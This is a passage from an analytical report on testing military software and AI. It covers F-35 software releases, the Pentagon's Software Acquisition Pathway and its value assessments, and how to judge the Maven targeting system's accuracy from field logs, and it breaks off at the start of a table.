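By early 2024 DOT&E had concluded that the process was "not working as intended". Ground laboratories and test aircraft could not keep up. The program added no significant simulation facilities, so engineers fell back on flying a version, finding faults, changing the code and flying again, which DOT&E called "fly-fix-fly". DOT&E found that trying to meet the six-month schedule had delayed new capabilities compared with the original plan. The program never released one version, 30R05, because it had unresolved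 faults and engineers needed to start on the next. An earlier increment gave the F-35A and F-35B a system that automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground, but the F-35C did not get it then because the program moved on before finishing the tests.

The program changed to a 12-month cycle in December 2021, but DOT&E's later figures for three successive versions show that the change did not solve the problem.

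| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First developmental flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release to squadrons | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not by September 2025 |
| All planned capabilities included | Yes | No | No |

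The middle column shows why it can be misleading to judge such programs by whether they deliver on time. Version 30R07 was on time but lacked some of what the program had planned for it.

Between March and May 2024, operational testers reported four faults in the most severe category in 30R08. In fiscal 2025 they filed 17 reports, six of them in that category. In both years many of the faults were regressions, meaning that a software change had broken a function that worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as evidence that the program had not tested enough for regressions before giving the software to operational testers.

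The operational testers' one effective power was to stop operational testing. Their joint team, which now includes British and Australian members, used it on 30R08 in February 2024 because of two critical faults and frequent instability. The team allowed limited testing to resume in October 2024. Full operational missions began only in September 2025, during a large exercise called Gray Flag, by which time DOT&E said the software had become more stable.

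The stop order did not ground any aircraft, and squadrons kept flying with earlier software. Follow-on testing caught serious faults before a general release, as it is meant to, and this explains part of the delay. Catching the same regressions in a laboratory would have been cheaper.

### What squadrons found and what they could not record

Operational units found other faults for themselves. In fiscal 2024 a Marine fighter squadron in California discovered a series of manufacturing defects in newly delivered F-35Cs that inspectors should have caught before delivery. DOT&E also cited the program office's own figures, which showed a 63 percent fall in such escaped defects between 2016 and 2023. The Marines' discovery is therefore evidence that inspection still fails at times, though not that quality was getting worse. It also says little about software. (Critics of early fielding make a broader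 charge, that it turns troops into testers.)

Software faults in flight are harder to count. When the F-35's sensors or displays become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them, which could be very dangerous in combat. The maintenance system does not record these resets automatically, and pilots seldom report them because reporting is cumbersome. Because of the same gap in the data, DOT&E could not measure during the initial test how often software trouble would spoil a mission. Only the contractor's engineers have tools that can identify the resets afterward, and those tools are proprietary.

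In March 2026, for the fourth annual report in a row, DOT&E asked for a system that would detect and log every reset. Despite the F-35's modern electronics, the government still has no reliable count of these resets, which are among the aircraft's most important software failures. Patriot crews in 1991 also went without recorded data, because they chose not to connect their recorders.

Records of ordinary breakdowns are much better. By early 2022 the US fleet had flown more than 200,000 hours, the point at which its requirements call for a full check of reliability. DOT&E could then follow each version of the aircraft from year to year. In fiscal 2023 the F-35A met two of its three reliability requirements, the F-35B met one and the F-35C met none. The data also indicated that more spare parts, or faster repair of broken ones, would do most to increase the number of aircraft fit to fly in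 the near term.

No designed test could have supplied so many flight hours. The method works because a mechanic can examine a broken part. Even so, government and contractor teams have to review the maintenance records together, which delays the results. Unlike a broken part, a mistaken label from a target-recognition model may, like an F-35 reset, leave nothing to inspect after the flight.

### Block 4 and the new computers

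The increments are part of a larger upgrade, Block 4. Losey explained in *Key tests for latest F-35s will begin in 2026* that Block 4 is meant to let the F-35 carry more weapons and to improve its target recognition and electronic warfare. Many of these improvements need Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a set of new processors, memory and cockpit displays.

Lockheed Martin planned to deliver the first TR-3 aircraft in July 2023, but the software did not work properly on the new hardware. The services refused to accept the aircraft, and the company parked them. The refusal was perhaps the strongest action anyone took on test evidence in the F-35 record. It came from the customers rather than DOT&E, and it worked because they had not yet taken delivery.

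A year later the program office, the services and Lockheed Martin agreed on a compromise. The company would deliver the aircraft for pilot training, with software that lacked some combat functions already available on older F-35s. The services had received 41 such aircraft by September 2024 and 158 a year later, out of a total of 812. The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) publicized DOT&E's finding that none of the 158 was capable of combat.

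The program has responded to the criticism mainly by changing its plans and management. It lengthened the software cycle, and the Pentagon's 2024 production decision made Block 4 a separate acquisition subprogram. The program office has also been reviewing which capabilities to deliver first. In January 2025, Losey reported, Lockheed Martin's chief financial officer said the TR-3 work might continue until early 2026. The changes may make the schedule more realistic, but they do not directly address DOT&E's complaint about regression testing.

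The program fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025, according to the annual report of March 2026. The first two software versions for TR-3 were unsuitable for operational testing, and DOT&E expected to begin with the third, 40R03. A year earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* had noted that this testing would start about two years after deliveries. In 2026 Buckby, a commentator for the website 19FortyFive, wrote that Block 4 was slipping toward 2031 and that Marine F-35s were flying combat missions over Iran with the older computers and software. The fleet as a whole can therefore fight, but its newest fifth still lacked the software to do so.

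### Competing for aircraft, instruments and money

Follow-on testers need the same aircraft that engineers need for development. When most of the developmental test fleet switched to TR-3, the program borrowed aircraft from the operational testers to keep working on the older configuration. This sharply reduced testing of a new guided bomb, the Small Diameter Bomb II. The test plan for 30R07 included 14 live drops from the F-35B, but the operational test unit completed only one, in September 2022, and the program postponed the rest to later software versions.

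The shortage is likely to continue. A full mission needs eight F-35s, and because some are always under repair, DOT&E calculated that the program must plan and pay for about 12. The aircraft also need the right computers and the instruments that score simulated combat. Forecasts in the March 2026 report showed too few aircraft with this equipment. The program was also short of money for weapons tests with 40R03. Beyond an early Block 4 release, it had contracted for only one more F-35 model for the simulator, which DOT&E called unacceptable. The program office said it would order more as the Block 4 plan matured.

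The operational testers carried out only three of the nine cybersecurity tests they had planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because the cyber team had lost many of its members.

Stealth testing shows DOT&E's limited authority most clearly. An F-35's coating and panels wear with use, which can make the aircraft easier for radar to detect. The initial test included 32 flights to measure this. The approved test plan required more measurements afterward, on two aircraft of each version, and in October 2023 DOT&E directed the testers to continue them. A year later DOT&E reported that nobody had made any, which violated both the plan and its own direction. The March 2026 report still listed none. By then DOT&E had approved a new annual plan on condition that the testers correct its shortcomings, and the aircraft had kept flying throughout.

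The Pentagon has also been slow to act on auditors' recommendations for sustaining the F-35. By March 2026, according to GAO, it had carried out only 14 of GAO's recommendations and had yet to carry out 32.

The F-35 is evidence that operational testing can continue after fielding and still find important faults. It is much weaker evidence that continuous testing will be quick or cheap. Each new software version created work for test pilots, laboratories and the simulator, and the program had not funded any of them well enough to sustain the pace it had promised. An AI system retrained every few weeks would create that work more often, although testers could do more of it on computers.

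The order of events matters as much as the amount of testing. The services had leverage over the TR-3 aircraft while the jets were still parked at the factory. A serious finding about the 649 aircraft they already owned meant modifying or restricting machines that squadrons needed every day. Ending the initial test earlier would have helped only if the simulator had been ready, which required money and flight data years before anyone could use the results.

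## The Software Acquisition Pathway: regular releases and yearly value assessments

The F-35 program tried to deliver new software every six months while buying the aircraft under rules written mainly for hardware. The Software Acquisition Pathway is a separate set of Pentagon rules for buying custom software. Programs that follow it must give troops usable software within about a year and then keep improving it. Users must also complete a yearly "value assessment", judging whether the software is worth its cost. This is one of the few regular assessments that US policy requires for systems already in service.

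### From first plan to regular releases

The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), or DoD Instruction 5000.87, sets the rules for the pathway. A program on the pathway does not count as a major defense acquisition program, however much it costs. DOT&E can still put it on an oversight list, and must then approve its test strategy.

Suppose the Army buys the target-recognition software for its reconnaissance drone this way, separately from the aircraft. In the planning phase, a sponsor, who speaks for the units that need the software, oversees a short statement of what they need. The program manager prepares an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. The two also draw up a user agreement, which commits units to provide operators who will try out early versions. It also assigns the authority to decide which features come first and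 whether a release is ready for operations. A senior official, the decision authority, then approves the move to the execution phase, which has three main steps:

1. Engineers build a minimum viable product, an early version with basic functions that users can try. The drone's might label only tanks and trucks, and only in daylight.
2. They improve it into a minimum viable capability release, the first version fit for operations. An ordinary application must reach this point, including suitable operational testing, within a year of the program first committing money to development. If the early version is already good enough, it becomes this release.
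3. New releases follow at least once a year. Faults that users find go into a backlog, a ranked list of work for later releases.

The pathway is more flexible for software embedded in a weapon. If the drone's model runs on board, its releases have to fit the aircraft's test schedule. Until units accept the aircraft for operations, the yearly delivery can go to a realistic test environment instead of troops.

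Acquisition programs must automate as much testing as they can. Typically, whenever a programmer changes the code, a computer rebuilds the software and runs a stored set of tests on it. After release, the software monitors itself and reports on its performance, security and anomalies. The Department of Defense instruction describes these reports as a source of data for "continuous operational test". Such monitoring is close to what advocates of a continuum want, although the reports lack ground truth against which to check the system's outputs.

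The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the instruction since 2020. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University lists no later version, and a software instruction that took effect in September 2026 still cites the original.

### What a value assessment asks

At least once a year after the software is fielded, the sponsor and users assess whether the mission improvements or savings it provides are timely and worth the investment. Test results should inform this assessment, but the instruction does not specify which results or how many. The decision authority, sponsor and program manager then use the assessment to judge progress, revise plans and designs, and decide how much to spend.

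The program office usually starts the process, according to the Defense Acquisition University's official guidance, *Value Assessment*. The office therefore often organizes the assessment of its own software, although a sponsor can take over. The guidance suggests measures such as accuracy, cost savings, operators' workload, trouble reports and the number of units using the software. It also suggests surveys of user satisfaction, including the net promoter score, which is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend the software minus the percentage who probably would not.

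The value assessment results in one of five ratings, from "no value" to "exceptional value". The suggested definitions are generous. Software can be rated "high value" for exceeding expectations in just one area, and the definition does not mention failures in other areas. In one of the guidance's examples, a program misses both its targets. It releases software four times a year instead of six, and 10 percent of its changes fail, against a target of less than 6 percent. It is still rated "moderate value", which is defined as meeting most expectations.

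In another example, user satisfaction rises from 63 to 72 percent and the rating is "exceptional". If these figures came from random samples of a large group of users, each survey would need about 200 respondents to clearly distinguish a nine-point rise from chance. The examples are only illustrations, and programs may write stricter definitions, but a program manager who wanted a good rating would have a lot of leeway to get one.

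### How it differs from an operational test

| | Value assessment | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The sponsor and users, usually at the program office's request | A test agency separate from the developers |
| Main question | Is the software worth its cost? | Can typical users carry out their mission with it? |
| Realism | Real use, plus any relevant tests and exercises | Conditions designed to resemble combat |
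| Sample size | No minimum, but possibly a year of use by many units | Planned in advance, often small |
| Ground truth | Often missing | Usually available, because testers set up the targets |
| Power to stop a release | None directly, though it can affect funding and plans | None directly, though it informs the decision |

The value assessment can show problems that an operational test cannot. Troops may be enthusiastic about a tool during a two-week test but stop using it a month later because it is slow or awkward, and a count of the units still using it would show this. Users also have good reason to complain about bad software. But the sponsor asked for the software and may not want to report that the money was wasted.

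Neither process gives the people who run it a veto. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (DoD Manual 5000.96, 2024) puts the program manager in charge of deployment to users. Elsewhere, it assigns the choice between delivery and deployment to the product owner, a member of the development team who works closely with users. A user agreement may make someone else responsible for judging readiness. Each program's test strategy is supposed to specify who decides what, so the answer can vary between programs.

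A poor rating does not automatically bring in outside scrutiny either. Programs report to the Pentagon's acquisition office twice a year, and the reporting format includes the five value ratings. But the 2020 instruction says the office will use the data to monitor the pathway as a whole, not to oversee individual programs.

### When users prefer a less accurate tool

Suppose the Army's drones use a model to label 10,000 vehicles a month. Engineers retrain it to recognize more types of vehicle and to label them faster. Testers try each version on 300 vehicles whose identity they know. The old version mislabels 15 (5 percent) and the new one mislabels 36 (12 percent). If the two versions were equally accurate, a gap this large would arise by chance only about twice in 1,000 comparisons.

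Operators like the new version because it is faster. They also trust it more, so they check fewer labels against the video.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 63% | 84% |
| Wrong labels per month, at the tested error rate | 500 | 1,200 |
| Share of wrong labels that operators catch | 80% | 25% |
| Wrong labels they report | 400 | 300 |
| Wrong labels that get through | 100 | 900 |

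Satisfaction has risen sharply and error reports have fallen by a quarter, yet nine times as many errors get through. Under the suggested definitions, assessors could rate the software "high value" because it exceeded expectations on satisfaction, even if they included the accuracy test. If they left the test out, they would probably not know anything was wrong.

A value assessment could catch the problem, since the guidance lists accuracy as a measure and encourages programs to use data from tests and field exercises. The Army could require a yearly check against known vehicles and decide in advance that no amount of user satisfaction can make up for an error rate above, say, 6 percent. The Department of Defense instruction does not require such a limit.

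A yearly assessment might also come too late, eleven months after the bad release, and its main use is to guide plans and spending. The Army would need to act within days, by going back to the old model or telling operators to check every label. The old model, however, does not recognize the new types of vehicle.

### Testing software that changes every few weeks

If the Army released a new model every four weeks and insisted on 60 trials with real vehicles each time, it would need 780 trials a year. DoD Manual 5000.96, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, tries to make frequent testing affordable by spreading it across the development process:

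- Before coding starts, operational testers help to define what "done" means for a piece of work, so that the definition reflects the mission.
- While the software is in development, developers run tests on each part and check for regressions. They share the results with testers in near real time.
- Before a release, testers assess whether users can complete a task from start to finish, and whether the software works with other systems and can survive a cyberattack.
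- At deployment, the operational test agency carries out an initial or follow-on operational test.
- Once the software is in use, operators monitor it. Testers help to supply data for the value assessment but do not decide the rating.

Many releases never reach troops, so there can be far fewer full operational tests than versions. A team may, for example, finish a version every two weeks and send most of them only to an internal test environment. The manual also allows testers to adjust the amount of testing to the risk, so a new map color needs less testing than a retrained model.

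The test agency must run an independent test when the data from development are not enough to judge the software under realistic conditions with trained users. It must also confirm that a unit can roll back to an earlier version if the new one causes trouble. In the drone example, this would matter more than the value rating. But someone still has to decide to roll back, and the manual does not set an error rate that requires it.

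The pathway's weak point may be resources for testing. Test strategies must cover mission scenarios in a realistic environment for every release, but test agencies have to put staff on development teams only "as resources allow". In the F-35 program, frequent releases came faster than the available testers and laboratories could handle.

Nickolas Guertin, then the head of DOT&E, and Alison Goodman had already argued that automated tests were essential but could not replace tests with real users. The ITEA Journal's *Test and Evaluation Across the Acquisition Life Cycle* (2023) summarizes their proposal, which appeared in the same issue as the continuum article. They wanted operational testers to look "left" at technical measures from development, then at how representative users carry out a mission, and finally "right" at whether the software remains suitable long term.

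The technical tests would show that the drone's new model makes more errors. A mission test could show that operators have stopped catching them, and later use might show that the enemy has begun to hide vehicles under netting. A computer can run the technical tests overnight on thousands of stored images, but mission tests and evaluation during later use need people. If engineers see the technical results every few weeks and keep the models that score best, they will gradually fit the model to the stored images. Those images then become less informative, so testers need to keep collecting new ones.

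### How widely programs use these methods

In March 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the whole Pentagon to make the pathway its preferred route for software in business systems and weapons, according to a summary by George Mason University (2025). He complained in the order, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (Department of Defense, 2025), that the Pentagon had struggled to move away from a hardware-centered acquisition process. The order will probably make value assessments more important, because they will cover more of the software in weapons.

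There is little public evidence on how well value assessments work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs, found that programs outside the pathway were increasingly using modern software methods. Most programs said they took account of user feedback, but few had user agreements, which give users a formal say in what gets released, and few said they had delivered or begun developing a minimum viable product. Because GAO's list consists of major programs, rapid prototyping and fielding programs, and planned weapons, the report provides little evidence on whether value assessments on the pathway lead to better decisions.

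An earlier GAO review helps explain the gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Ensure Full Implementation of Agile Principles* reported that the Pentagon required Agile methods, which involve short development cycles and frequent feedback, on the software pathway but not for other weapon programs.

DOT&E and the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering have tried to gather more direct evidence by surveying programs about government testing under the 2020 instruction. The latter's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* invites programs to take part but gives no results. It says that participants will remain anonymous and that officials may publicize positive lessons. Anonymity should encourage honest answers, but a collection of best practices could easily leave out the releases that went wrong.

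Public accounts of named AI programs on the pathway are also hard to find. The closest example in the Pentagon's own guidance is the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle. In July 2022, the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* added a case study of the program, which combined the software pathway with a faster route for prototypes. This entry shows that a robotic weapon could use the pathway for its software, but not how users rated that software or whether a rating ever changed a release.

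In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, traced a fictional AI purchase and a conventional software purchase through the planning phase, checking at each step whether Pentagon policy specified what the program office should do. They found that the pathway handled frequent delivery and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing which version of a model came from which data, deciding when to retrain, and dealing with drift. Other Pentagon documents filled some of these gaps, but program offices had to find them and work out how they applied. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway instead of creating a new route.

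Their method can show what the rules leave out, but an experienced program office might fill the gaps itself. Their list of the main policy documents, compiled in November 2025, also omits DoD Manual 5000.96.

### The September 2026 instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on September 8, addresses some of these gaps. It covers nearly all Pentagon software outside early research and prototyping, keeps the yearly value assessments, and confirms the pathway as the preferred route. It also calls for developmental and operational testing to form "a seamless continuum of integrated test activities". This puts the continuum into Pentagon policy for software, less than a year after GAO found that it was missing. Developmental and operational testers can share a test event but must evaluate the data separately, which preserves some of the independence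 that Congress wanted.

Much of the attention went to its rules for using AI to write code. Programmers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through reviews and security tests like those for human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Developers remain accountable for the result, as Harper (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. These rules should catch some bad code, but they may also move the bottleneck to review and testing. If AI lets a team write code several times faster, releases will have to wait unless reviewers and operational testers keep up.

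The rules for software that contains AI matter more for the drone. Before deployment, the Army would have to set measurable performance benchmarks and verify that the model meets them, then monitor performance against them continuously while units use the model. This is a much stronger requirement than a yearly survey and could have caught the rise from 5 to 12 percent within weeks. To measure errors, the Army would also need ground truth, which regular exercises could supply. The instruction does not specify how far performance may fall before someone must act, or who must act.

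## Maven Smart System: judging a targeting AI from its use

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for finding targets and planning strikes. More than 100,000 people use it, and commanders relied on it heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. Use on that scale produces far more data than any designed test, which is an advantage when judging the system by its record in service. But a log of what the software found contains almost nothing about what it overlooked, and the Pentagon has published little about how it checks what the software finds or misses.

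### From drone video to a command system

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the platform that became Maven Smart System. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, took over the image-recognition models in 2023.

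According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, vision models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels. The platform shows each detection on a map with other intelligence. In 2024, the command responsible for the Middle East drew this intelligence from 179 data sources. The platform then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike the target. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

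Palantir later added large language models to Maven to search and summarize intelligence reports and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first of these models on the military's classified networks. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted reports and that people still decided on targets. In 2026, after a dispute over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked the label in August. If the Pentagon replaces Claude anyway, Claude's test results will be weak evidence of how its successor performs.

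The number of Maven users has grown quickly. A 2024 contract was meant to extend the system to thousands of people at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Staffs are also starting to use it for work well outside targeting, including logistics and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

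### Trials in the field

Project Maven's first field trial, in Somalia, went badly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described the trial to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The models labeled each video frame separately, so the labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using the models. The project sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help adjust the display. Later, during a live raid, a model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections in this period were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026).

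The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system further in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in a basement and now takes place three times a year. In a 2020 exercise, soldiers fired a rocket at a tank that an AI program had located and identified. OODA Loop, quoting Bloomberg, described this as a first for the Army.

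*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research center, describes how the corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. Each cycle led up to an exercise, which quickly exposed what did not work. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made one algorithm worse, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had visibly dropped.

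The best-known result from these exercises is that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is a large gain in productivity, but it does not show how many of the targets were right. Army leaders also wanted a unit to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

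### Accuracy figures, old and new

Published accuracy figures mostly come from before 2025, and the models have changed a lot since. In one comparison with analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and the analysts did so 84 percent of the time. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Such percentages are hard to interpret unless the testers explain whether they counted missed objects, false alarms or both.

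In Ukraine in 2022, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that US staff gathered new satellite images and had software companies retrain the models overnight. By Kraus's account, the corps was soon passing Ukraine as many as 70 possible targets on some days, and 267 on its busiest. This is good evidence that field experience can expose a problem and prompt a quick repair, but the number of targets passed on does not measure how accurate the repaired models were.

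Officials have since claimed large improvements without publishing comparable figures. NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* states that Maven's models have improved to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. It does not specify the objects, the conditions or the people used for comparison. In May 2025, NGA's director said that the models' time lag, a measure of speed, had improved by 80 percent in a year (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point was more cautious about machine learning in general and wrote that algorithms can surpass people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy.

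### The Iran campaign

In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible without it, according to CSIS. They struck 13,000 in 38 days. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that classified use of the system rose 89 percent in a month and that its language models processed about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in one day. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. She warned that people were losing the ability to cross-check the results at that speed.

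These figures measure how much the military did and how fast, but not how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found or how many it identified wrongly. Planners could have selected many of the first day's targets before the war, and Manson herself cautioned that the total was not necessarily due to AI. Accounts also differ on which language models took part. Most name Claude, but IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* also credits Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI.

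On the first day of the campaign, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors. If the reported cause is right, better image recognition would not have prevented this strike. A model can identify a building correctly even when the database entry about its use is years old. Video of the strike would confirm only that the weapon hit the intended building.

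### Who has tested it

The public record describes several kinds of testing but almost no results. Probasco describes the Scarlet Dragon exercises as operational tests within the development cycle, and they brought together soldiers, developers and evaluators under fairly realistic conditions. But the corps leading the development also ran them, so the exercises lacked the independence that Congress requires for a major program's initial operational test. The project also hired MORSE Corporation to set up continuous testing.

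NGA launched a pilot program to accredit image-recognition models in August 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024). By May 2025 it had accredited two, one of which Maven used. A year later it was inviting companies into a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). In Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, Whitworth describes accreditation as an evaluation of how a program develops and tests its models. Such an evaluation is useful, but a model developed through a sound process can still fail in a place its developers never sampled.

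The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which took over Maven Smart System in 2026, is also responsible for testing. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said after the Iran campaign that the office was testing its algorithms diligently. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 has no entry for Maven among the defense-wide or Army programs. The omission is not very surprising, since the Pentagon did not order the platform to become a formal acquisition program until March 2026.

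Outsiders do not know Maven's current error rates for different objects and theaters, how often analysts reject a label, or what error rate would lead someone to withdraw a model. They know even less about the language models, whose mistakes can be subtle, such as leaving the one important report out of a summary. Classified tests may well answer some of these questions, but Maven's budget is secret, and Kraus notes that the project has for years been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests.

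In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the capacity to evaluate AI has fallen behind its use. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised from one to eight the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models for its most secret networks, without a matching increase in evaluators or test facilities. It also aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release, which leaves evaluators little time.

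### What a log leaves out

Maven's records come from real users in real conditions, and they are plentiful. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. Volume matters most for rare events, including some that few test planners before 2022 would have thought to include, such as a tank without a turret. If a certain kind of vehicle appears in one scene out of 10,000, a test with 300 randomly chosen scenes has only a 3 percent chance of including it, while a million scenes from the field would contain about 100.

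The main weakness is missing ground truth. Suppose Maven flags 150 objects in a month and later checks show that 120 are real targets. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are real, is 120/150, or 80 percent. Its recall is the share of all the targets present that it found:

recall = real targets flagged / all targets present

The model found 92 percent of the targets and missed 10 if 130 were present, but found only 30 percent and missed 280 if 400 were present. The log is the same in both cases. The enemy could easily account for the difference by moving 270 more vehicles into the area under netting that the model cannot see through, and a commander reading the log might conclude that the area was nearly empty.

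Even the 80 percent figure is reliable only if somebody checked all 150 objects or a random sample of them. Analysts are more likely to check the objects that matter to them or that look convincing. Suppose they check the 50 that the model is most confident about and find 48 real ones. The precision calculated from the log is then 96 percent, although only 72 of the other 100 objects are real. Damage assessments after strikes have a similar bias, because they cover only the objects that somebody chose to strike.

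Operators in the exercises switched off failing algorithms, which is sensible but distorts the performance record. If units turn a model off whenever it snows, its log will contain mostly results from good weather, and its recorded average accuracy will rise.

An operator's agreement, recorded in a log, can also be mistaken for proof that the system was right. One officer described his work to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Suppose operators approve all 120 real targets and 24 of the 30 false ones. If every approval is counted as correct, precision appears to be 144/150, or 96 percent, and this figure rises as operators defer more to the system. NGA wants more feedback from analysts to reach its models, which should help if the analysts check the output carefully. If they don't, developers could train the next model on the last one's mistakes.

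Comparisons between versions are especially unreliable because nobody controlled which version was used in which conditions. Units might use an old model for 100 labels in the desert and 900 in snow, and a new model for 900 in the desert and 100 in snow. If the old model is right 90 percent of the time in the desert and 55 percent in snow, and the new one 88 and 50 percent, the new model is slightly worse in both places. Yet its overall score is 84 percent, against 59 percent for the old model, because most of its labels were in the desert, where both models are more accurate.

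### Repairing the record

Evaluators can correct much of this without stopping operations. Analysts can estimate the number of missed targets most directly by examining a random sample of the scenes in which the software flagged nothing. Suppose there were 10,000 such scenes that month, each containing at most one missed target. An audit of 300 scenes would find about eight missed targets if the software had missed 280 in total, and usually none if it had missed 10.

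Proving that recall is good takes a much larger audit than revealing that it is very poor. If analysts checked 300 scenes and found no missed targets, Maven could still have missed nearly 100, which would put its recall at only about 55 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 90 percent, they would have to check about 2,000 scenes and find no missed targets. A system that had missed only 10 targets would pass that audit about one time in nine. The audit also takes up analyst time that Maven is supposed to save, and an analyst may be unable to see a tank under netting either. For hidden targets, the auditors need a different source, such as radar or an image taken after the vehicle has moved.

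To compare two versions of a model fairly, engineers can run both on the same live images but show operators only the old model's output. In the table, the old model flagged 150 objects, of which 120 were real.

| Flagged by | Objects | Real targets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 130 | 115 | 15 |
| Old model only | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| New model only | 60 | 45 | 15 |

Analysts need to check only the 80 objects on which the models disagree, because the other 130 count equally for both. The new model found 40 more real targets with the same number of false alarms, so it did better on that month's images. But if those images contained 400 targets, it still missed 240.

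Estimating the total number of real targets from the overlap between the two models could give a figure that is far too low. The old model found 120 real targets, the new one found 160, and both found the same 115, which suggests a total of 120 × 160 / 115, or about 167. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking some animals and seeing how many they catch again. But it assumes that one model's misses are unrelated to the other's, and two models trained on similar images will tend to miss the same hidden vehicles.

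Silent running does not put troops at risk from an untried model, but it nearly doubles the computing needed for image recognition while it lasts. That is a serious burden because, as Harper reported, Pentagon officials consider secure computing capacity one of their biggest challenges. Silent running also cannot show how operators will behave once they see the new labels. The comparison is also somewhat biased, because operators may point a drone's camera at something the old model flagged, and the test then cannot show where they would have pointed it if they had been using the new model.

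Evaluators can test operators and software together by seeding the data with known cases. During an exercise, they might park 50 vehicles at recorded positions without telling the analysts. If the system finds 30, its recall for such vehicles is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 45 to 74 percent. They can also insert some deliberately wrong labels and count how many the operators accept, which measures deference to the software far better than a log of approvals. But seeded cases include only the tricks evaluators have thought of. In a live system they are also dangerous, since a fictitious target could divert a drone or even lead to a strike on a real place. The software would have to block any attempt to act on a fictitious target without revealing to operators that it is fictitious.

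A withheld test set is a collection of labeled images that developers never see. An independent group runs every new version of the software on the same set, which takes little time. Labeling the images is the expensive part. Training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on labeling data. The set also goes out of date, so the group has to keep adding scenes from the field, including targets that audits found the software had missed. A set assembled before 2022, for example, would have contained few snow-covered Russian tanks.

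### Which questions need a designed event

| Question | What field data can show | What needs a designed event |
|---|---|---|
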